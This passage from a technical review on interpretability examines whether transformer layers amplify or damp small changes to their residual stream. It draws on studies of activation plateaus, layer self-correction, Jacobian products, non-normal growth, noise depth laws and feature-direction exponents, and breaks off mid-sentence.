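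| Text | Method | Next token in Chinese | Next token not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Fixed length | 68.1% | 11.2% |
| Wikipedia | Length chosen per token | 69.1% | 10.6% |
| Other web text | Fixed length | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Other web text | Length chosen per token | 77.9% | 6.6% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither group. The improvement is small, but it is good evidence that the boundaries are related to what the model does, because the method finds them from the stretching alone, without using the output.

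However, a basin is only a region that the layers stretch less than they stretch nearby regions, so its gain could still be above one. Plateaus also need not be a sign of error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that models may have learned a general robustness, or that real states may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers return nearby points to that surface. Either would damp many small changes without the layers having to clean up interference between features.

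### Layers that partly undo the layer before

A more direct kind of correction appears in ordinary runs, where no states are altered. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared the contributions that different layers make to the same token, over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was already there, the cosine similarity between their contributions should be around zero or positive.

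Neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average value of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4 for some pairs. This pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Layers further apart did not systematically oppose each other.

Two independent random vectors in a space with 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity of −0.1 or lower, but that value is still far from complete cancellation. If two neighbouring contributions are equally long and have a similarity of −0.2, the later one removes only a fifth of the earlier one.

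Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was not consistently present after 5 per cent of training, but it appeared at about 21 per cent and strengthened from then on. MLPs seem to do most of the correcting, since they oppose both the attention part and the MLP before them, while attention parts tend to reinforce one another.

Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether the later layer responds to the earlier one. They multiplied one layer's contribution by a number between 0 and 2 and passed the altered stream to the next layer. The larger they made the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer, especially early in the model, added output that pointed partly in the missing direction, a form of self-repair. The correction started to weaken once the contribution exceeded two or three times its normal size.

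The correction is selective. In the notation used earlier, a layer passes on a small change $\delta$ and adds $A\delta$ to it. Patrawala and colleagues computed $A$ and made it symmetric by averaging it with its transpose:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^{\top})$$

If part of a change points along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer multiplies that part by $1 + \lambda$. The part disappears when $\lambda = -1$ and grows by half when $\lambda = 0.5$.

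About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. For pairs of layers that opposed each other, the most prominent directions in the earlier layer's contribution fell into two groups, one with eigenvalues near −1 and one with eigenvalues near 0.5, so the later layer cancelled some parts of the contribution and enlarged others. In pairs that did not oppose each other, most of these eigenvalues were near zero. The 50 directions examined in each case accounted for only a little over 15 per cent of the contribution's variance.

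To explain this, Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the right one. There was more self-correction on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words such as "sustainability". This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, and the researchers say they did not test it explicitly.

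This correction probably doesn't create plateaus, because GPT-2 has clear plateaus even though its neighbouring layers don't systematically oppose each other. A stack of layers can evidently flatten a plateau gradually without each layer undoing part of what the previous one wrote.

There is also a gap between cancelling a direction and damping a change. Making $A$ symmetric drops the part of the layer's response that stands at right angles to the change. Take a layer that turns every change in a plane by 90 degrees and keeps its length:

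$$I + A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of $S$ are −1, as they would be if the layer cancelled every change. But every change comes out the same length, in a new direction. An eigenvalue near −1 therefore shows that a change has left its original direction, not that it has shrunk.

### When the trace of an added vector fades

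Experiments that add a vector and follow it through the model face the same problem. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" or "origami" to the stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then compared the altered stream with the normal one at each later layer, using the projection

$$\frac{(h_k' - h_k) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

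where $v$ is the added vector, and $h_k'$ and $h_k$ are the altered and normal streams at layer $k$. This is the length of the part of the difference that still points along $v$. It decayed exponentially over the later layers, and the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards one. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens the change.

A falling projection alone cannot show that later layers damp a change. If later layers turn a difference of length 6 by 80 degrees without shortening it, its projection onto the original direction is only about 1. We would also expect the projection to fall if the model represents the same concept along different directions in different layers.

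The cosine similarity is better evidence, because it reflects a difference in any direction except along the stream. But it measures the difference only relative to the size of the stream. If the difference is half as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the similarity is 0.89. If the stream then grows tenfold and the difference keeps its length, the similarity rises to 0.999. The relative gain is one tenth, although no layer has removed any of the difference.

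The model's answers show that the added vectors still had an effect. Hahami and colleagues gave the model ten sentences, added a vector at the tokens of one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. With a vector of length 5 added at layer 2, the model picked the right sentence 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

The model answers at the last token, where no vector was added, so the information must have reached that token through attention. With five sentences to choose from, the researchers also checked which answer the last token's residual stream favoured at intermediate layers. It was correct 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent by layer 12 and 72 per cent by layer 20, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The vector's effect on the answer therefore became easier to read even as the vector's own trace faded.

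An injected vector can change a model's answer without the model detecting it. Hahami and colleagues injected a strong vector at the first layer they tested and asked the model whether it had noticed an injected thought. The vector shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by 3.19 logits towards "yes". It caused a similar shift, 3.22 logits, on unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so it had made the model more inclined to say yes in general. This still matters for the question of damping, because the vector had a substantial total effect even though later layers had supposedly removed its trace.

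Vectors added in the second half of the model did not help it pick the right sentence. Hahami and colleagues think too few layers remained to turn the signal into an answer before it faded. The residual stream vector is also longer in late layers, so an added vector of fixed length is a smaller share of it, and part of the decline may come from this weaker intervention.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives another example of an effect that leaves its expected direction. The study trained a separate steering vector for each layer to improve a model's reasoning, and the vectors worked about equally well at different layers. The shift caused by an early layer's vector soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, so it did not simply turn into them as it passed through the model. Anyone looking for the effect only along those later vectors would have concluded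 that it had disappeared.

Sometimes the effect does seem to fade along with its trace. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it over many steps. The researchers altered the model's internal estimate of how far the process had got and tracked that estimate with probes, simple models trained to read it from the stream. After a change at layer 6, the readings in the final blocks were almost the same as in a normal run. Steering at early layers had also failed to have the intended effect, which is consistent with the probe readings. Extreme changes, however, left a lasting discrepancy even in deep layers.

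*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar recovery in ordinary language models. The researchers rotated the part of the stream lying in a small set of directions by just over 100 degrees. In models that use all their weights for every token, its angle returned to within about one degree of normal by the second-to-last layer. Because of this recovery, the researchers tested how those directions affect the model's behaviour by scrambling them at about 70 per cent of the model's depth, where fewer layers remained to correct the change, and they repeated this for every token the model generated.

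## Whether trained networks enlarge or shrink small changes

An older theory predicts how small changes grow or shrink in a network with random weights. Its predictions are a baseline for judging the effect of training.

### What random weights do

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied plain networks, in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights, adds random constants and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, such as tanh. In a wide network, one layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change by an average of

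$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\, z)^2\right]$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the weights, $q$ is the mean square of the inputs to the neurons, and $z$ is a standard normal variable. So $\chi$ is the average squared gain of one layer. The value of $q$ often settles within about four layers, after which absolute and relative gain are the same.

If $\chi$ is below one, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, where two similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. If $\chi$ is above one, the network is chaotic, and similar inputs become less alike.

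$\chi$ also affects training. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that the gradients used to adjust the weights grow or shrink by the same factor when they pass backwards through the layers. In the ordered phase, the squared difference between two inputs falls by a factor of $e$ every $-1/\ln \chi$ layers, which is about 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and 100 for $\chi = 0.99$. Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain networks of many depths on two sets of small images, and training worked only if the depth was not much greater than this number of layers. A very deep plain network can therefore learn only if it starts close to $\chi = 1$.

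A layer with a residual connection adds its output to its input, so it turns a change $\delta$ into $\delta + A\delta$, where $A\delta$ is the resulting change in the layer's output. With random weights, $A\delta$ is on average at right angles to $\delta$, so the squared lengths add and the change gets longer. This fits the result Yang and Schoenholz (2017) derived in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, that gradients in random residual networks can grow but not vanish. The growth is usually slower than exponential. With tanh, it is exponential in the square root of depth, so quadrupling the number of layers only doubles the exponent. With ReLU and no normalisation, it is still exponential in depth.

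Transformers also have normalisation, which Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, included in a theory of untrained pre-norm models. Let $q$ now be the mean square of the stream's entries, and let $m$ be the amount that an MLP adds to it. In the simpler version of Alekseev's theory, passing through the MLP has two effects:

$$q \;\to\; q + m = q\left(1 + \frac{m}{q}\right), \qquad \text{squared gain} \;\to\; \text{squared gain} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{q}\right)$$

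The factor is the same in both, so the MLP lengthens an average change as much as it lengthens the stream, and the relative gain is one. Attention also lengthens the stream, but in a long text it spreads a change at one token so thinly that the change hardly grows. Attention's relative gain is therefore slightly below one. As $q$ increases, $m/q$ shrinks, and the absolute gain grows only as a power of depth. Alekseev compared the theory with vision transformers of 128 blocks. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values.

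An untrained transformer thus neither amplifies nor strongly damps an average change relative to the stream. Training can alter this in either direction, because a layer can learn to make $A\delta$ point along $\delta$ or against it. A trained residual network that shortens an average change in absolute terms must have learned to do so.

The number of layers that a change passes through doesn't determine whether it grows or shrinks either. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AG-REPA*, describe a "butterfly effect" in audio generators, where a change at the first layer passes through every later one. But they add that the product of those layers' Jacobians may amplify, preserve or weaken the change.

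### Products of Jacobians in trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They then multiplied the Jacobians of all layers together.

The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the product are its gains along a set of perpendicular directions. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised them by the effective rank:

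$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective rank is $k$ if $k$ directions have the same gain and all others have a gain of zero. The product over all 32 layers of Llama had an effective rank of 6.7, although the stream has 4,096 dimensions. The last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436. For Gemma, the product over 42 layers had an effective rank of 5.9, in a stream of 2,560 dimensions.

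Training produces this concentration. Fernando and Guitchounts compared OLMo's weights from before and after training and found that the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 to about 42. This is about an eightfold fall, although they describe it as two orders of magnitude. The true fall may be larger, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values when calculating these products, so the untrained model's effective rank could not exceed 512. The same limit applies to the figure of 436 for Llama's last layer.

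A low effective rank shows that the gain is concentrated in a few directions, but not whether changes in the other directions shrink. Suppose seven directions have a gain of 1,000 and the remaining 4,089 have a gain of 1. The effective rank is 7.06, and no change gets shorter. If every gain is a thousand times smaller, the effective rank is still 7.06, but no change gets longer, and changes in the 4,089 directions shrink to a thousandth of their length. Either the amplification view or the damping view could therefore be right about a model with an effective rank of seven.

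The low rank implies that random changes are a poor guide to the largest gains. If seven directions out of 4,096 shared all the gain equally, the gain for a random change would typically be only $\sqrt{7/4096}$, or about 1/24, of the gain for a change in one of those directions. Such a model could lengthen a change in one of the seven directions twentyfold and still slightly shorten a typical random change.

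### Two limits of the calculation

The Jacobians differ from text to text, so averaging them before multiplying changes the result. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged them over the 1,000 texts in a follow-up test, which gave 7.1 for Llama. They do not say whether they also averaged them for the main product, but they probably did, because its value of 6.7 is close to 7.1.

Averaging over texts can hide gain. If a layer multiplies a change in some direction by 3 on half of the texts and by −1 on the other half, the average is 1, as if the layer left the change alone. The product of averages describes what the layers do to a change on all texts alike, and may miss large gains that occur only in certain contexts. But the concentration is probably not an artefact of averaging. Fernando and Guitchounts point out that James Golden found a similar collapse in Llama 3.2 3B in 2025, using matrices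 built from the model's state during a particular run. Those matrices hold the nonlinear parts fixed, so they do not measure how the model responds to a change.

The other limit matters more for amplification. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's vector through a copy of the layer with no other tokens in the context, so its attention weight was always one, whatever its query and key. The Jacobians therefore leave out any effect of moving attention from one token to another, which is how small signals determine the answer in the circuits described earlier. They cover the MLPs, normalisation and the fixed linear part of attention.

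### How near the late layers come to doing nothing

The same Jacobians can be used to check the claim by Sun and colleagues that deep layers come close to the identity. The matrix $A = J - I$ describes how a layer's contribution responds to a small change in the layer's input. We can measure the size of a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama, the ratio of the size of $A$ to the size of $J$ was between 0.518 and 0.963, and it fell with depth. So late layers do respond less to a small change, as Sun and colleagues argue. But by this measure even the least responsive layers do much more than copy their input, which would give a ratio of zero.

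Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether each layer produces its largest outputs in the directions to which the next layer responds most. They measured the overlap between each layer's 64 leading output directions and the next layer's 64 leading input directions, on a scale from 0 to 1 where chance gives about 0.016. The average was 0.016 for Llama and 0.032 for trained OLMo.

The gains of neighbouring layers therefore do not generally compound at their highest rate. They could still compound over longer stretches, since a layer can pass a change almost unaltered to a later layer that enlarges it. In OLMo, the overlap was also clearly higher for the responses $A$ without the identity, reaching 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Some neighbouring layers there therefore build on each other's leading directions.

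### Growth that eigenvalues do not reveal

In the middle layers of Llama, only 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues have a magnitude above one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, so these numbers might suggest that the middle layers shrink most changes. But a matrix can enlarge a change even if all its eigenvalues are below one. Take

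$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9. A change along the first coordinate shrinks by 10 per cent at every step. A change along the second coordinate also loses 10 per cent per step, but each step adds five times its current value to the first coordinate. After $n$ steps, the change $(0, 1)$ has become

$$B^n \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5n \times 0.9^{\,n-1} \\ 0.9^{\,n} \end{pmatrix}$$

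| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the change | 1.0 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

The change grows about 19-fold in ten steps and takes 55 steps to fall below its original length. It eventually vanishes, as the eigenvalues imply, but at the end of a 32-layer model it would still be six times its original length.

Matrices that behave like this are non-normal, meaning their eigenvectors are not perpendicular. A non-normal layer can turn a change in one direction into a much larger change in another. Each layer in a real model also has a different matrix, so the eigenvalues of the individual layers don't determine even the long-run behaviour of their product.

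The toy matrix also shows why such growth lowers the effective rank. The two singular values of $B^{10}$ are 19.4 and 0.006, so nearly all the gain is in one direction and the effective rank is 1.00. If the 5 were a 0, both singular values would be 0.35 and the effective rank would be 2.

Fernando and Guitchounts did much the same to the trained models. One can write any square matrix as

$$J = Q\,(\Lambda + N)\,Q^{*}$$

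where $Q$ changes the coordinates without changing lengths, $\Lambda$ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, and $N$ has entries only above the diagonal. In the toy matrix, $N$ is the 5. They multiplied $N$ by a factor in every layer and recalculated the effective rank of the whole product:

| Model | $N$ removed | $N$ as trained | $N$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
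| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing $N$ made the effective rank about six times higher in all three models but hardly changed it in untrained OLMo. Replacing $N$ with a random matrix of the same size raised the effective rank to about 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the arrangement of the entries matters as well as their size. Without $N$, Llama's effective rank is 45.4, which is still only about 1 per cent of its 4,096 dimensions, so much of the concentration in that model remains.

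The test also provides evidence about gain, because the overall size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude as Fernando and Guitchounts restored $N$. They interpret this as the temporary growth that non-normal matrices allow. That may be right, but part of the increase is expected, because restoring $N$ also makes each layer's matrix larger. $N$ accounts for about 83 per cent of the sum of squared entries in the most non-normal of Llama's layers and about 22 per cent in the least non-normal. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the size of the product with a random but equally large $N$.

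### Following a small change through the layers

Jacobians describe infinitely small changes to one token. *Chaos in reason* also tracks finite changes through whole layers, including attention to other tokens. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They shifted one token's starting vector slightly in several directions and measured how far the resulting streams were from the original after each layer.

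The difference grew fast in the first few layers, stayed roughly the same through the middle of the model, and shrank in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the middle layers mix information from the context and that the last layers shrink the difference as the model's next-token prediction settles. They did not test this interpretation. Phi-4-mini showed the same pattern.

These are absolute lengths. If the stream grows through the middle layers, as it does in most of the models discussed so far, a change whose length stays flat there shrinks relative to the stream, and it shrinks faster at the end, where its length falls. The early growth could be amplification in relative terms too, if the change grows faster than the stream in those layers.

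Residual layers with random weights lengthen an average change, so a trained model whose last layers shorten it has learned weights that oppose at least some changes. The growth in earlier layers is less informative, since random weights would also cause growth, though not necessarily as fast.

In the middle layers, the size of the difference was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change. A power-law fit gave an exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial change made the later difference 1.99 times as large. A product of Jacobians predicts this proportionality, so in this range the Jacobian is a good guide to the effect of finite changes.

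Once the initial change was below a certain size, making it smaller no longer reduced the later difference, because most of that difference came from rounding errors. The model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which represents numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.0005. If Jing and colleagues also used 16-bit arithmetic, rounding may explain part of the growth they observed for the smallest vectors they added to Llama-2-7B.

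A change that stays small in every layer can still alter the text the model writes. The researchers compared pairs of runs that started from slightly different vectors and always chose the most likely next token. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs first produced the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Eventually the difference was enough to make the runs choose different tokens. Each run then had a different text to continue, and the two quickly diverged.

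So the decisive enlargement in these runs came from choosing a token, not from the layers. It also depended on attention to carry the difference forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With a window of intermediate length, they often didn't diverge either, because the altered prompt passed out of the window while the runs were still producing the same tokens. Testing only the next token would therefore miss some effects of a small change.

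### How proportional growth fits with plateaus

These results may seem to conflict with activation plateaus, mostly because the experiments measured different things. If the later state moves in proportion to the initial change, it should not stay flat and then jump.

The experiments used changes of very different sizes. The shifts that set off the diverging texts were about 0.0004 long, while the plateaus in GPT-2 small extended to turns of about 40 degrees. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a tiny distance, even on a plateau. In the toy stack of layers described earlier, a stream at position 0.1 lies on a plateau, and two layers shrink a shift of 0.001 to 0.000088 and a shift of 0.002 to about twice that. The response is proportional even though the layers remove more than nine tenths of the change. An exponent near one therefore shows that the changes were small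 enough for a straight-line approximation, but not whether the layers enlarged or shrank them.

The response must stop being proportional to the change once the change is large enough. When Jing and colleagues added vectors of different lengths, only the smallest reliably grew relative to the stream in the middle and late layers. If the response were proportional, vectors a hundred times as long would have had the same gain. Unless rounding explains the growth of the smallest vectors, the response in that model stops being proportional well before a change is as large as those in the plateau experiments.

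The measures also differ, because plateau curves often show movement only as a share of the total distance between two states. Suppose two streams start 10 apart and end 200 apart, and moving the first stream by 1 towards the second moves the later state by 2. The change has doubled in absolute size, but it has fallen from 10 per cent of the distance between the streams to 1 per cent, so the curve looks flat.

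Finally, the changes started in different places and pointed in different directions. *Chaos in reason* altered a token's vector before the first layer, just ahead of the fastest growth. The plateau experiments mostly started after the first layer, at the last token, and often moved the stream towards the state of another real text. None of this proves that the two kinds of result agree. To show that, someone would have to enlarge the same change step by step in one model, from a tiny fraction of the stream's length to most of it, and report both the absolute and the relative gain.

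### Amplification and depth

If every layer enlarged changes, deeper models should be more sensitive to small errors. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight matrix and to the inputs of those matrices. The noise was a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the typical size of the entries. Tarawneh defined a network's amplification as

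$$G = \lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right]}$$

where $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the predicted probabilities without and with noise, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The proposed law for a network of $D$ layers is

$$G^2 = G_0^2 + \kappa s^2 D$$

Here $G_0^2$ comes from the parts of the network whose number does not depend on depth, $\kappa$ is a constant that differs between networks, and the network multiplies each layer's contribution by $s$ before adding it.

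$G$ combines the effects of noise at all places in the network, so despite its name it is not the gain of a single change. The derivation assumes that noise from any layer reaches the output with the same relative strength, which amounts to a relative gain of about one per layer. As in the estimate by Liu and colleagues for changes in weights, $G$ grows with depth because a deeper network has more sources to add up.

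The law can still serve as a test of compounding. If each layer multiplied earlier errors by $g$, the sources would add up to

$$\sum_{l=1}^{D} g^{2(D-l)} = \frac{g^{2D} - 1}{g^2 - 1}$$

Going from 12 to 24 layers doubles the sum when $g = 1$ and makes it nearly 11 times as large when $g = 1.1$.

Tarawneh measured how $G$ changes with depth and fitted a power law, $G \propto D^{\rho}$. Pure addition of equal sources gives $\rho = 0.5$.

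| Network | Layers | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 4–24 | 0.55 |
| Residual MLP, $s = 1/\sqrt{8}$ | 8–64 | 0.29 |
| Residual MLP, $s = 1/\sqrt{D}$ | 8–64 | −0.06 |
| Image network with convolutions, pre-norm | 4–64 | −0.03 |
| Vision transformer, pre-norm | 2–32 | −0.06 |
| GPT-2 | 12–48 | −0.57 |

The law fits the MLPs, where $G^2$ grew roughly linearly with depth. Doubling the depth of plain MLPs multiplied $G^2$ by about 2.1, so there was little compounding. Tarawneh also measured the compounding directly and found that errors inherited from earlier layers grew by 1 to 5 per cent per layer. In the deepest networks, $G^2$ was somewhat above the linear trend, which is consistent with slight compounding. These MLPs were only 32 neurons wide, and Tarawneh trained them briefly on small images.

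When Tarawneh added noise during training as well, plain MLPs learned to shrink inherited errors by 2 to 4 per cent per layer. This supports the idea that networks learn to damp errors that would otherwise hurt their predictions. In residual MLPs, however, training with noise did not change how much each layer amplified or shrank inherited errors, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

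The assumption behind the law did not hold in the trained transformers. In the vision transformers, $G$ fell slightly with depth, which Tarawneh attributes to mild damping learned in training. One would expect $G$ to grow very slowly, because in pre-norm networks each later contribution becomes relatively smaller as the stream grows. The theory for random weights therefore does not reliably predict even the direction of the trend.

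In GPT-2, $G$ fell from 7.26 in the 12-layer model to 3.39 in the 48-layer one, even though noise enters at 96 places in the smaller model and 384 in the larger one. Dividing $G^2$ by the number of places and taking the square root gives a typical sensitivity per place of 0.74 in the smaller model and 0.17 in the larger one. It also took twice as much noise to halve the larger model's accuracy in predicting the next token.

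This does not prove that later layers in the large model damp changes more strongly. Noise inside a layer alters what that layer adds to the residual stream. If layers add less relative to the size of the stream, the noise has less effect even before later layers act on it. GPT-2 models also get wider as they get deeper, from 768 dimensions to 1,600, so depth may not be the cause.

$G$ can differ widely between language models of the same depth and width. Pythia-410M and GPT-2 medium both have 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions, but $G$ was 29.7 in Pythia-410M and 5.5 in GPT-2 medium. The two smallest Pythia models, with 6 and 12 layers, had even higher values, 84.8 and 52.7, and did not respond in proportion to the noise. Per unit of noise, their predictions moved 1.87 and 1.56 times as much at a noise level of 0.2 per cent as at 1 per cent. Tarawneh suspects that a few extremely large values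 in their streams are responsible. In all four GPT-2 models, the response at the two levels was proportional to the noise to within about 1 per cent.

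## Why the direction of a change decides whether it grows

Two changes of equal length can affect later layers very differently. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to the outputs of MLPs and found that a vector's length correlated only weakly with the change in the model's prediction loss. The effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction.

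Much of that range could be chance. A small change affects the loss only through the part of the vector that points along the loss gradient, so a random vector almost at right angles to the gradient has almost no effect. Among 1,000 random vectors of equal length, the largest effect would typically be more than a thousand times the smallest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give a better indication of how much direction matters, because they took the median response over 30 texts. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, changes in the most responsive directions moved the model's predictions up to about 70 times as much as changes in the least responsive ones. This divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the gain may differ by a factor of about eight.

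Whether later layers amplify a small contribution therefore depends on whether it points along sensitive directions.

### Turning a state until it leaves its plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether models treat feature directions differently from other directions. If later layers clean up interference, as the theory of computation in superposition predicts, they should respond to a change along a single feature and suppress one that is spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. Their main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, works as follows:

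1. Record the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of a five-token text.
2. Turn this vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the state at the second-to-last layer has moved.
4. Find the smallest angle at which this distance, as a median over 30 texts, exceeds a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle.

They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions. For each pair, they set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions could reach separately.

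Their main candidates for feature directions were contrastive directions, which they calculated by subtracting the average state for one set of texts from the average for a matching set. For gender, one set contained "He ran home" and the other "She ran home". They made 33 directions this way, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs of directions whose cosine similarity was below 0.1 in magnitude and made each pair exactly perpendicular.

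### The exponent p

Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions on their own. A mixture consists of $\cos\varphi$ of the first direction and $\sin\varphi$ of the second, and has a plateau-breaking angle $\alpha$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the equation

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

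to the measured angles, with $p$ as the only unknown. Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. For an even mixture, where $\varphi$ is 45 degrees, the equation becomes

$$\sin\alpha = 2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}} \,\sin 30^\circ$$

| $p$ | How much further the even mixture must go | Its plateau-breaking angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 5% | 31.5° |
| 3 | 12% | 34.1° |
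| Infinite | 41% | 45.0° |

When $p$ is 2, the two parts of the change combine as in Pythagoras' theorem, so only the total length matters after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is. When $p$ is above 2, an even mixture of the two directions must go further to break the plateau than a change along either one alone. When $p$ is infinite, the plateau breaks only if the part along one of the directions exceeds that direction's own threshold.

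This kind of selectivity requires a nonlinear response to finite changes, such as a neuron with a threshold. A Jacobian cannot produce it. The later change it predicts has squared length $\lVert J\delta \rVert^2$, which is a quadratic function of $\delta$, so this is the case $p = 2$. A quadratic function can be more sensitive to some directions than others, but it has only as many independent sensitivities as the stream has dimensions, so it cannot be more sensitive to a much larger number of feature directions than to all their mixtures.

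### What the test found

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested directions from two automatic methods for finding features, sparse autoencoders and MELBO, both explained below. As controls, they used random directions, the principal components of the stream (the directions along which it varies most), and averages of differences between randomly paired states. The last control uses the same calculation as the contrastive directions, but the paired texts have no concept in common.

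| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences of random pairs | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the source of the texts. The mean $p$ was between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variant. When they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

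Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a toy network whose true features they knew. The network has fewer neurons than features, and it removes noise from inputs in which two of thousands of possible features are active. The exponent $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The true exponent in language models could therefore be well above 2.3 if contrastive directions only roughly match the model's own features. But the toy network is so different from a transformer that the researchers put little weight on the exact numbers.

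The measured effect is small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two directions needs a push only 5 per cent larger than a single direction does. The experiment mixed only two directions at a time, but if the formula also held for more, the effect would be larger for a change spread over many features. An even mixture of $k$ perpendicular directions would need a push $k^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a single direction does. For 4,096 directions, that is 1.7 times as large at $p = 2.3$ and 4 times as large at $p = 3$.

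A quadratic response could also produce an apparent $p$ above 2 if the later effects of the two directions partly cancelled. A cosine similarity of about −0.09 between those effects would let an even mixture go 5 per cent further before breaking the plateau. Reversing one direction would test this, because the effects would then reinforce each other and the mixture would break the plateau early. This explanation seems less likely than selectivity, because the cancellation would have to be common among feature pairs but not among the controls.

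The exponent only compares directions with their own mixtures, so it also does not measure how sensitive a direction is. Two directions could have very large gains and still give $p = 2$. A high exponent does not identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest $p$ and found ones that did not otherwise behave like features.

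### Searching for the largest later effect

MELBO searches for sensitive directions directly. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $v$ of fixed length $R$ to the MLP output of an early layer, at every token, so that it becomes part of that layer's contribution. They then adjust $v$ to move the state at a later layer $k$ as far as possible. In its simplest form, the method maximises

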